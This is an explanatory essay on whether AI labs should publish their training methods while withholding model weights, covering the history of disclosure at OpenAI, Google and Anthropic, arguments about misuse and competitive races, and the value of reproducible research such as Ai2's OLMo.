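# Should AI labs publish their training methods when they withhold model weights?

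## What a lab can publish besides the weights, and how practice changed

A large AI model consists of an architecture, the design that determines how data pass through its layers, and weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. A training program feeds the model text or images, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. Anyone with the architecture and weights can run the finished model, while someone who knows how the developer trained it can try to build a similar one from scratch if they also have data and a great deal of computing power.

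AI developers ("labs") therefore decide separately whether to release the weights and whether to publish the methods. The methods, or recipe, are everything except computing power that someone would need to train the model again. They include the architecture, the code, the settings, the preparation of the data and the order of the training steps. Most public argument has been about releasing weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep the weights of their strongest models private and let customers use the models over the internet, but they could still publish papers explaining how they built them. Until about 2020 the leading labs usually published such papers, and now they rarely do. Whether they should depends largely on what outsiders can do with a recipe but no weights.

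### The parts of a model

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists about twenty components that a developer can share or withhold independently. The table shows the ones that matter most here.

| Component | What it is | What access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The final numbers after training | Alone, nothing; with the architecture, running or adapting the model at very low computing cost |
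| Architecture | The types of layers, their connections, the inputs and outputs | Alone, a better understanding of how to train similar models |
| Training code | The program that builds the architecture and adjusts the weights | Rebuilding the model from scratch and training it end to end, given data |
| Optimized hyperparameters | The best settings found for the model and its training | Skipping an expensive search; a better model for the same computing cost |
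| Data processing code | The code that obtains, cleans, generates and loads data | Reproducing the whole supply of training data |
| Training data | The text, images or other material | Studying what went in; with the architecture and code, training the model |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that only certain researchers and engineers hold | Training more advanced models more efficiently |

Hyperparameters are choices such as the number of layers, and finding good ones can mean training many trial models, which is why a published list saves other people real money. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that papers and code do not record. Seger and colleagues call it often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced models. A lab could publish every file it owns and still leave much of this out. (An employee who changes jobs takes it along, whatever the lab's publication policy.)

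Some entries in the guide serve both safety and capability. One is the instructions for people who rate a model's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. Another is the safety code that developers wrap around a finished model to block harmful uses. That code shows how the developer tried to prevent misuse, which helps both researchers who want to improve the safeguard and people who want to get round it.

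Publishing methods also makes stolen weights more useful, since weights can't be used without the model's architecture. In early 2023, Meta made the code for its language model LLaMA public but offered the weights to researchers case by case. A week later, somebody leaked the weights. Seger and colleagues point out that when the weights of a model with public code leak, the public in effect has the whole trained model.

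Their main argument, though, is that some highly capable models likely to appear soon will be too risky to open-source, at least at first. Such models might help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Once a model is open-sourced, users can switch off its safeguards or train new dangerous abilities into it, and the developer can't recall it or make anyone install a fix. Developers can also get many of the benefits of openness more safely, for instance by releasing a model in stages or giving auditors and researchers special access.

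The report defines "open-sourcing" as publishing at least the architecture and the trained weights, and nearly every step of its argument depends on the weights being public. For example, people need the weights to strip a model's safeguards. A lab could accept the whole argument and still publish its training methods, or reject it and keep them secret, so the argument does not settle whether labs should publish their methods.

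Seger and colleagues briefly discussed code without weights in 2023. They wrote that an outsider with enough computing power and data could train the model, and that the resulting weights would differ from the originals but might work as well or better. Realistically, they thought, only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford to do this. They put the computing cost of training a frontier model at $10–100 million and cited a projection of $1–10 billion in coming years.

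That protection weakens with time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million by the estimate they cite. By September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000, a tenfold fall in a little over two years. So a recipe for a frontier model is of little direct use to most readers when it is published, and more of them can use it later, when the frontier has moved on. Rival companies and governments can use it at once. The high cost of training therefore gives little reassurance to a lab worried mainly about competitors, but rather more to one worried about lone criminals, at least for a while.

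Seger and colleagues recommended that standards bodies, developers and open-source communities work out fine-grained standards for releasing each component, based on what different combinations let people do. They named the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the industry's Frontier Model Forum among the bodies that might contribute. They described their own guide as only a start and did not try to say which components a lab should publish.

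Weights and methods can come apart in all four ways:

| | Methods published | Methods withheld, wholly or in part |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights released** | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Llama 2 (Meta) |
| **Weights withheld** | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |

OLMo is a fully open model, meaning that its makers released the weights, training data, code and recipe. Llama 2, from 2023, is an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights, subject to some conditions in Meta's licence, but Meta did not release the training data. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and sold access to the model, but its 2020 paper gave the architecture, the number of parameters (175 billion), the mixture of training data and many of the settings. OpenAI published almost none of this for GPT-4 three years later. These categories are rough, since a lab that publishes a paper without code discloses less than one that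 publishes both.

### From the Transformer paper to GPT-4

All four of these models use the Transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. The Transformer relates each word of a passage to the others to determine what matters. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. Publishing such discoveries was normal at the time. Many machine-learning researchers had trained in universities, where people expect to share results, and OpenAI's founders had said in 2015 that they would "freely collaborate" with others.

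OpenAI was also the first large lab to draw public attention to what it was withholding. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs, and said it would not release the weights, training code or dataset. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI said it was withholding the rest because people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The post mentions no commercial reason. It quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

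In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many organizations did so at first and to allow time for discussion. It also conceded that the innovations behind GPT-2 were so basic to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field. When it released a larger version in May 2019, it considered, among other factors, how likely others were to replicate and publish such a model, and how soon. Writers on publication policy call this counterfactual possession, the chance that someone would have obtained the knowledge anyway.

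OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the 124-million-parameter model in February 2019 and ending with the weights and code of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the experiment. A student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University had independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided against publishing after talking to other researchers, while the Brown group published, partly to show that replication was feasible. By November OpenAI had concluded that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results from what it had already released.

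OpenAI had also found minimal evidence of misuse. The team watched public forums, where it saw some talk of misuse but little skill, but Solaiman and colleagues say this could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals. It is also hard to tell whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and this time OpenAI withheld the account of how it built the model as well. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, that it had learned to predict the next piece of text from public and licensed data, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback had followed. It declined to give the architecture in any more detail, the size of the model, the hardware, the training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training), the construction of the dataset or the training method.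 One plot shows how carefully it did this. OpenAI wanted to demonstrate that it could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, using a formula in which the model's error *L* falls with training compute *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the smaller models, and *c* is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used. OpenAI published the form of the law and a graph of how well it worked, but rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4's compute equaled 1. Readers could therefore check the shape of the curve but couldn't tell how large the training run was.

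OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such models as its reasons for withholding the details, without ranking them. It said it would share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

The next day, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details of GPT-4 (James Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and that many other firms wanted to do the same thing. He expected safety to matter more as models grew more powerful, and called OpenAI's earlier openness a mistake. Vincent also raised a third possible motive, legal exposure over copyrighted text in the training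 data. Sutskever answered that training data is technology and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data included pirated material.

Sutskever repeated the ranking a month later in a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). Asked whether safety or money had driven the closure, he said that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the reason and that the field was in a competitive phase. His answer is good evidence about motive because safety would have been the more flattering explanation.

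Sutskever's safety argument is harder to apply to methods. At Stanford, he gave the example of an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, renting the space and hiring the technicians. That is a reason to keep people from getting such a model. It is a reason to hide a training method only if somebody would use the method to build such a model and would not have worked it out otherwise. Sutskever moved between "open-sourcing" and disclosing research as though they were the same question, and many people in the later debate have done the same.

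### Google closes up

Google had been slower to change. Its AI research division, under Jeff Dean, had published nearly 500 papers since 2019, and Dean had encouraged staff to publish much as a university would. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to a May 2023 Washington Post report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, Dean told his staff in February 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. The Post cited two people with knowledge of the meeting. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* adds, from the same report, that Google also sped up its product launches, so the delay before publication may not always have been long.

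Two years later, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, had made its vetting of research papers stricter. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former research scientists, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces their main points. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published, and the lab held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One current researcher could not imagine the lab publishing the Transformer papers for general use today.

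A six-month embargo is a modest restriction if the paper then comes out in full. The vetting may matter more. Three former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad beside others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that the lab also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting an invention and protecting a reputation are both commercial motives, but withholding a paper to protect a reputation keeps back information that users and safety researchers would want, rather than an innovation rivals could use, and does nothing to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

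These reports rest on anonymous sources, some of whom had left the company, and people whose papers a committee has blocked are not neutral about it. Still, the accounts from 2023 and 2025 agree on the motive for the new rules, and neither gives safety as the reason. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs that Norwegian start-up, doubted that Google would now release something like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as readily as it once did. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek has published detailed papers along with its weights. Anthropic was already withholding capabilities research, and gave safety as its reason.

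### What the labs disclose in 2026

The long documents that now accompany new models contain very little about how the developers made them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports at length on tests of safety and robustness, but its section on data and training describes the process in two general paragraphs. They state that OpenAI used diverse datasets, filtered them (partly to reduce personal information), and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering. The section doesn't give the model's size or training compute, or a reason for omitting them. OpenAI has disclosed slightly more about hardware than it did for GPT-4. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas. Nobody can calculate the training compute from that number without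 knowing how long the processors ran.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, is about 200 pages long, with less than one page on training data and process. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. It names its web crawler, mentions removing duplicates, and says that later training aimed to align the model's behaviour with a published statement of values. None of this would help a competitor much. The word "proprietary" suggests a commercial reason for secrecy, though a lab with safety reasons might use it too.

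European law has led labs to disclose somewhat more. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the official form. OpenAI ticked the top band for every kind of material, reporting more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source, and said it had generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialized models, both its own and third parties'. But the top bands have no upper limit, and the summary doesn't include proportions, filtering code or training steps. It gives copyright holders and regulators more information than the system card does, but an engineer who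 wanted to rebuild the model would still lack nearly everything in the GovAI guide.

Google issues short "model cards". In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it was including more essential information than in earlier cards and hoped that more detail about the training dataset would help developers. The cards can still include little about a model's design. In a robotics model's card published in July (Google DeepMind, 2026), the architecture section names the Gemini model on which Google built the system and refers the reader to that model's card.

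Google discloses more about Gemma 4, a family of smaller models whose weights anyone can download. It describes four architectures in the family and gives the number of parameters for each. But the chip maker NVIDIA offers a version of one of these models, and its catalogue lists the amounts of text, images and video in the training data as undisclosed.

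## The case for withholding methods, in whole or in part

People who want AI labs to keep their methods private fear two harms. The first is misuse, in which someone who couldn't have worked out how to build a dangerous model builds one from a published recipe and hurts people with it. This worry is mainly about people with modest skill and money. The second is a faster race among the few organizations that already train large models. Publishing can lead rival companies and governments to build such a model sooner than they otherwise would have, leaving everyone less time to make it safe, even if none of them means any harm.

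### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

On misuse, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research does more to cause harm than to help people prevent it. They wrote soon after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed ideas from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the maker, allows time for a fix and then tells the public, and this often makes software safer. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same would hold for AI. They proposed judging a disclosure by these factors:

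1. **Counterfactual possession.** Attackers may discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another, in which case publishing adds little. The same goes for defenders.
2. **Capacity to absorb and apply.** Attackers have to notice the research and understand it, and they may need a great deal of money, equipment or further knowledge to use it.
3. **Resources for finding defences.** Publication helps more if it prompts many additional people to look for a solution.
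4. **Whether a defence exists.** A small change removes some weaknesses, while others are part of how the system works.
5. **The cost of spreading the defence.** The owner of a website can fix it for all users at once. The owner of a building with a flawed master-key system has to replace the locks.

Disclosing software flaws does well by these criteria, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Publishing uranium enrichment methods does badly, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

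Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits the way people deal with one another. In a case they cite, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. No software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detection software might help, but someone would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, not benefits such as scientific progress, so one can accept their conclusion and still think a particular paper is worth publishing.

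Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what the lab releases. A scientific insight helps strong research groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, since strong ones can rewrite it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who can't afford to train the model.

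A paper might show how to train any model for half the usual computing cost. A criminal group would almost certainly not have found this method itself, though a leading lab might have. But if a model capable of helping with serious crimes costs $100 million to train by the old method, anyone using the new one still needs data, engineers and $50 million. The paper therefore gives the ability to train that model only to groups that can spend between $50 million and $100 million, and few of those are criminals. The paper also does little for defence, because it reveals no particular attack and so gives defenders no flaw to patch. Defenders can train models more cheaply too, but the large technology companies that would do so are also the defenders most likely to have found the method themselves. Considering only misuse, publishing the paper is slightly harmful.

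The harm from publishing methods grows as papers accumulate, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging a whole line of research rather than a single paper. If each paper halves the price of a $100 million model, three papers bring it down to $12.5 million, and seven bring it below $1 million.

The effect on the race is larger and immediate, because a rival with $1 billion to spend can now train as if it had $2 billion. Shevlane and Dafoe did not try to weigh this effect. They considered deliberate misuse, covered careless use in an appendix, and set aside wider effects of proliferation such as military instability. Their case for caution is therefore strongest for code and tools that someone could soon use against a victim, and weaker for general training methods, which mainly help well-funded developers.

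Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish a method should disregard the chance that someone else will publish it anyway, and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If every group excuses itself by pointing to the others, every group publishes. That is a sensible way to write a common rule, but a lab acting alone also has to predict what withholding the method will achieve. If a competitor publishes the same method a month later, the lab has delayed the method's publication by a month.

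### Algorithmic secrets and rival states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument about the AI race. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that American labs must protect their "algorithmic secrets" from China as carefully as their weights, and sooner. Stolen weights go out of date, so he thought weight security would matter most once labs had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. But he believed labs were already developing the methods for AGI in 2024, and a good method stays useful for later training runs.

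He also estimated what the secrets are worth. By his figures, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or roughly 3. If a country keeps all its new methods from a rival for *t* years, its advantage is

*A*(*t*) = 10<sup>0.5*t*</sup>

which comes to tenfold after two years and a hundredfold after four. Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so a year's worth of leaked methods would cancel them. The calculation gives an upper limit, since it assumes that the rival discovers nothing for itself in the meantime.

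Aschenbrenner takes his historical example from the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Leo Szilard urged him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work. With no published figure to correct him, the German project pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German effort. That probably overstates the effect of one measurement, but the episode does show that withholding a single result can matter. The secrecy worked because few people knew the result and the Germans' own measurement was wrong. By contrast, Aschenbrenner says that thousands of people at AI labs have access to the most important secrets.

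In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A later date would make the matter less urgent and give rivals longer to find the methods themselves, but the methods could still be useful to them.

A more serious difficulty is that secrets can leak even when labs don't publish them. The leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024, but Aschenbrenner himself thought the secrets were escaping through party gossip, job offers and poor computer security. He joked that the labs were sharing their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. If he was right, a lab that only stops publishing hides its methods from other researchers but not from the people he most wants to keep out. He therefore also proposed vetting staff,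 dividing them into separate groups, and eventually having them work in secure rooms with government help. He expected this to slow research somewhat but thought it was worth it.

The US government has since moved partly in this direction. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told agencies to work with leading developers to protect the developers' innovations from hackers and disloyal insiders. The plan also encouraged open-source and open-weight AI, so it did not adopt a general policy of secrecy.

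### Publishing only the safety research

Labs can also withhold part of their work. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out that a lab can choose what to release, when, and to whom. They add that few researchers publish everything another group would need to repeat their work easily, often for practical or commercial reasons. DeepMind's six-month embargo delays release, while Anthropic's policy mostly concerns what is released.

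Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into three groups. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general or cheaper to run. Alignment capabilities research develops new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science tests whether models are safe and studies how they work. Anthropic publishes work from the last two groups but generally not from the first, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It says it fears that a race to develop AI could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems.

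Alignment capabilities are a difficult category. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots safer but also much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges the dispute over whether that was "really" safety research and says it was. In practice, the company has not treated any field as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

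Anthropic's later conduct broadly fits the policy. In 2025 it published long studies of the computations inside one of its Claude models and released tools that let others do similar work on open-weight models, while its 2026 system card contains very little about training. But a lab can speed up the race without publishing anything. Anthropic recognized this in 2023, when it said it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities and had held back the first Claude in 2022. It now sells some of the strongest models available, and competitors can see from each one what they need to match.

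The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, doubted that sharing even safety research was safe. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most results private unless staff decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

Soares explained the worry with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks upper and lower bounds through a calculation to show how large the error might be. It makes calculations more reliable without making them faster, and Soares said that if MIRI's ideas were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. He thought it was very hard to predict which one MIRI's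 work would resemble. He also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider whether each idea was dangerous. He admitted that the policy had a real drawback, since it would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems.

One commenter on the forum post *On MIRI's new research directions* found MIRI's policy of withholding research sensible because it would help researchers focus. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. The policy has produced little such data, because outsiders can't see what MIRI withheld and so can't tell whether any of it would have helped or harmed.

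In 2018 MIRI was trying not to hand insights to capabilities researchers, and it now wants governments to stop some of that research altogether. According to a copy of its research page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, MIRI focuses on halting the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers. A draft international agreement that its governance team published in 2025 would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs.

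### Whether safety research speeds up capabilities

Anthropic's policy works only if people can tell the two kinds of research apart before publishing. That can be hard with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. It looks like pure safety research, but it may also help engineers improve the network, as understanding a machine often does.

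In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan found very few capability gains that had depended on interpreting particular networks. This didn't reassure them much, because they suspected that interpretability wasn't yet good enough to do much for anything, and that better tools would help both capabilities and safety. They recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

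The researchers consulted disagreed about secrecy. Neel Nanda wanted a large, thriving field and opposed secrecy, though he thought authors should still consider whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher. He added that researchers should usually choose a different project if publishing the results would do harm. Stephen Casper agreed, and thought that mechanistic interpretability might matter little to engineers either way. Soares would have preferred a community whose members shared findings only with each other and promised not to use them to improve capabilities. Much of the disagreement arises because Nanda's side sees a small field that needs recruits, while Soares's side sees far more people ready to use each insight for capabilities than for safety.

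An architecture called H3 had already given them a case to argue about. Attention, the central operation of the Transformer, compares each token with the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which needs less computation for long texts, but in 2022 such models were noticeably worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier. In the other, it saw pairs of letters and numbers and had to give the number paired with a given letter. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had argued earlier that year that abilities like these account for most of a Transformer's capacity to learn from examples in its input.

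Attention scored 100% on both tasks. S4D, an existing state space model, scored 35.6% on the first and 86% on the second. Fu and colleagues then designed the H3 layer to add the abilities S4D lacked. One part stores the last few tokens, another can hold a value for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs by other signals from the input lets the layer compare tokens. H3 scored 100% on the first task and 99.8% on the second. The improvement carried over to ordinary web text, as the table shows. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

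| Model (about 125 million parameters) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Anthropic's safety paper helped outsiders design H3, a more efficient architecture, within the year. It is unclear how much the paper helped, because the letter-and-number task was older and several of H3's designers had already worked on state space models. They might have found the weakness without the paper.

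In 2023 Chan played down the case in a reply to the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. He wrote that earlier papers had also credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew none of the resulting advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. His argument looks weaker now. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) treats H3 as the last major step before Mamba, a more successful state space model whose state updates depend on the input, and describes H3's fast code as a direct ancestor of later code for such models. Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* that hybrids, which combine attention with layers such as Mamba, are rapidly becoming the dominant choice for frontier models. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. In 59 records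 of model releases, they found that hybrids were spreading but that designs still varied a great deal. They could classify only what developers had disclosed, so nobody outside the closed labs knows how far those labs have adopted hybrids.

The line of research that H3 belonged to outlasted it. In another example, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the sustained study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements to models, though much of that study was informal. Sorting papers by subject will therefore let some useful capabilities ideas through. It can still hold back a good deal, because much capabilities work, such as a cheaper training recipe, is clearly not safety research.

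### Reviewing papers one at a time

If sorting by subject is too crude, someone could examine each risky paper individually. The best-known attempt was in biology. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity urged *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, and the journals published both papers in full. Redaction was difficult partly because officials had no ready way to give the missing details only to legitimate flu researchers.

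The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The flu papers described a specific pathogen with an obvious danger, whereas a training method serves almost any purpose. Health officials could also use the mutations to watch for dangerous strains in the wild, and few training methods offer a similar defensive benefit. Finally, the flu researchers wanted to publish while outsiders urged restraint, but leading AI labs often want to withhold their methods anyway, which leaves little for a reviewer to do if they can only block publication.

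Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions to govern publication decisions, partly so that labs couldn't cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. They also suggested assessing risks before a project starts, as medical researchers do when they submit proposals to an ethics board. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, made similar recommendations in 2021. It asked research leaders to consider harmful consequences earlier and to praise staff who identify them, and it asked conferences to set up a separate review for high-risk papers.

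In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. It replaced the statement with a checklist the following year, and reviewers can refer papers with ethical problems to specialists. The checklist now includes a question about what safeguards authors have adopted when releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. It also includes a question about whether the paper describes the training in enough detail for others to reproduce the results, but none about safeguards for dangerous training methods.

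## The case for publishing methods

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung et al., 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers accepted at two leading conferences. In the survey, 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. 59% also supported reviewing work before publication if it might do harm. Only 17% of the people invited took part, and opinion may have changed since language models became a big business.

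People who still want labs to publish have several different aims, and some of these depend on methods much more than others do.

### Faster progress

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that publishing speeds up everyone, including the lab that publishes. He spent 12 years at Meta, first as founding director of its research lab FAIR and then as chief AI scientist (Fortune, 2025). FAIR published widely and released PyTorch, a code library that much of the field uses to build and train models.

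In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun argues that researchers publish so that others can challenge an idea, try to repeat the result and look for something better. A student who can't afford to test an idea on a large dataset can publish it for a reader who can. Staff at a secretive lab can also fool themselves. LeCun says he has seen ideas rise through the hierarchy of industrial labs and look amazing because nobody challenged them. He thinks publishing also helps managers, because good scientists don't want to work where they can't discuss their research, and because citations show what outsiders think of long-term work that managers struggle to judge.

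LeCun says publication is most useful for basic research and less useful near a product, where the work depends on know-how and the company's own infrastructure. A company that wants to keep its competitive edge will stop publishing at some point between the two. Much of a frontier recipe, such as the exact data mixture and settings, is close to the product. LeCun's argument therefore supports publishing a new architecture or training idea more strongly than publishing everything someone would need to rebuild the latest model.

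However, secrecy doesn't seem to have held the leading labs back much. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed little for years about how they build their models, and they still sell some of the strongest ones. Google published the Transformer, and OpenAI then built a business on it. Google had patented parts of the architecture, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla told *Science* (as excerpted on the blog Roughly Daily) that he didn't think anybody was paying Google for it.

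One reply is that secretive labs benefit from other people's papers. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay says that nearly every major architectural advance in modern AI came from published research that others could criticize and build on. If every lab had kept its methods secret from the start, all might have moved more slowly. But this gives a lab a reason to want its competitors to publish. Its own reasons to publish are mostly the benefits LeCun describes in hiring and quality control, which may not make up for what it gives away.

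LeCun replies that human-level AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs, which will take the whole scientific community, and that a problem someone can solve in secret was probably not very hard. The second claim is difficult to test, because any problem solved in secret would then count as easy. He also warns governments that secrecy for safety or geopolitical reasons will slow their own research, though people who think AI is advancing too fast would see that as an advantage.

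Meta has not been consistent about openness. The first LLaMA paper, in February 2023, listed each source of training data and its share. Five months later, the Llama 2 paper described the data only as a new mix of publicly available material, but the Llama 3 paper of 2024 was much more detailed. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that safety concerns meant the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. LeCun confirmed in November that he was leaving, as Meta turned towards more powerful language models under a new AI chief.

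LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is secretive in some ways. Begeek's *World models* (2026), a French article from September, reports that an AMI cofounder declined to describe what the company was preparing and later wrote that it was still researching and building, with no product or timetable to announce. Begeek suggests that start-ups like AMI fear competitors would copy their plans. This secrecy is about products, which fits what LeCun says about companies. But Begeek also gives one example of how secrecy can hinder work. The head of Physicl, which supplies data to such companies, said Physicl could make more useful data if it knew what its customers were working on.

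### Results that others can check

Scientists also publish methods so that other people can find out whether their results are right. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that makes OLMo, argues in *Who gets to understand AI?* (Ai2, 2026) that trust should come from evidence that independent researchers can examine, and not only from a developer's assurances. It points to outside studies that relied on OLMo or on the material released with it:

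| Researchers | Subject | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Arb Research and several universities | Whether reworded copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress (they can) | Training data and intermediate checkpoints |
| Northeastern and Johns Hopkins | Demographic bias in clinical uses; whether the date at which a model says its knowledge ends is accurate | Weights, internal representations, training data and records of its origin |
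| University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and MD Anderson Cancer Center | How models reason about drug names | OLMo 3 and Ai2's search engine for very large collections of text |

The first study shows most clearly why weights alone are not enough. A model trained on a test question can answer it without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. Developers can delete exact copies of the question from the training data, but reworded copies are harder to find. Someone with only the finished weights could suspect this problem from a high score but couldn't search the training data for reworded copies. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, also let researchers see how the model changed.

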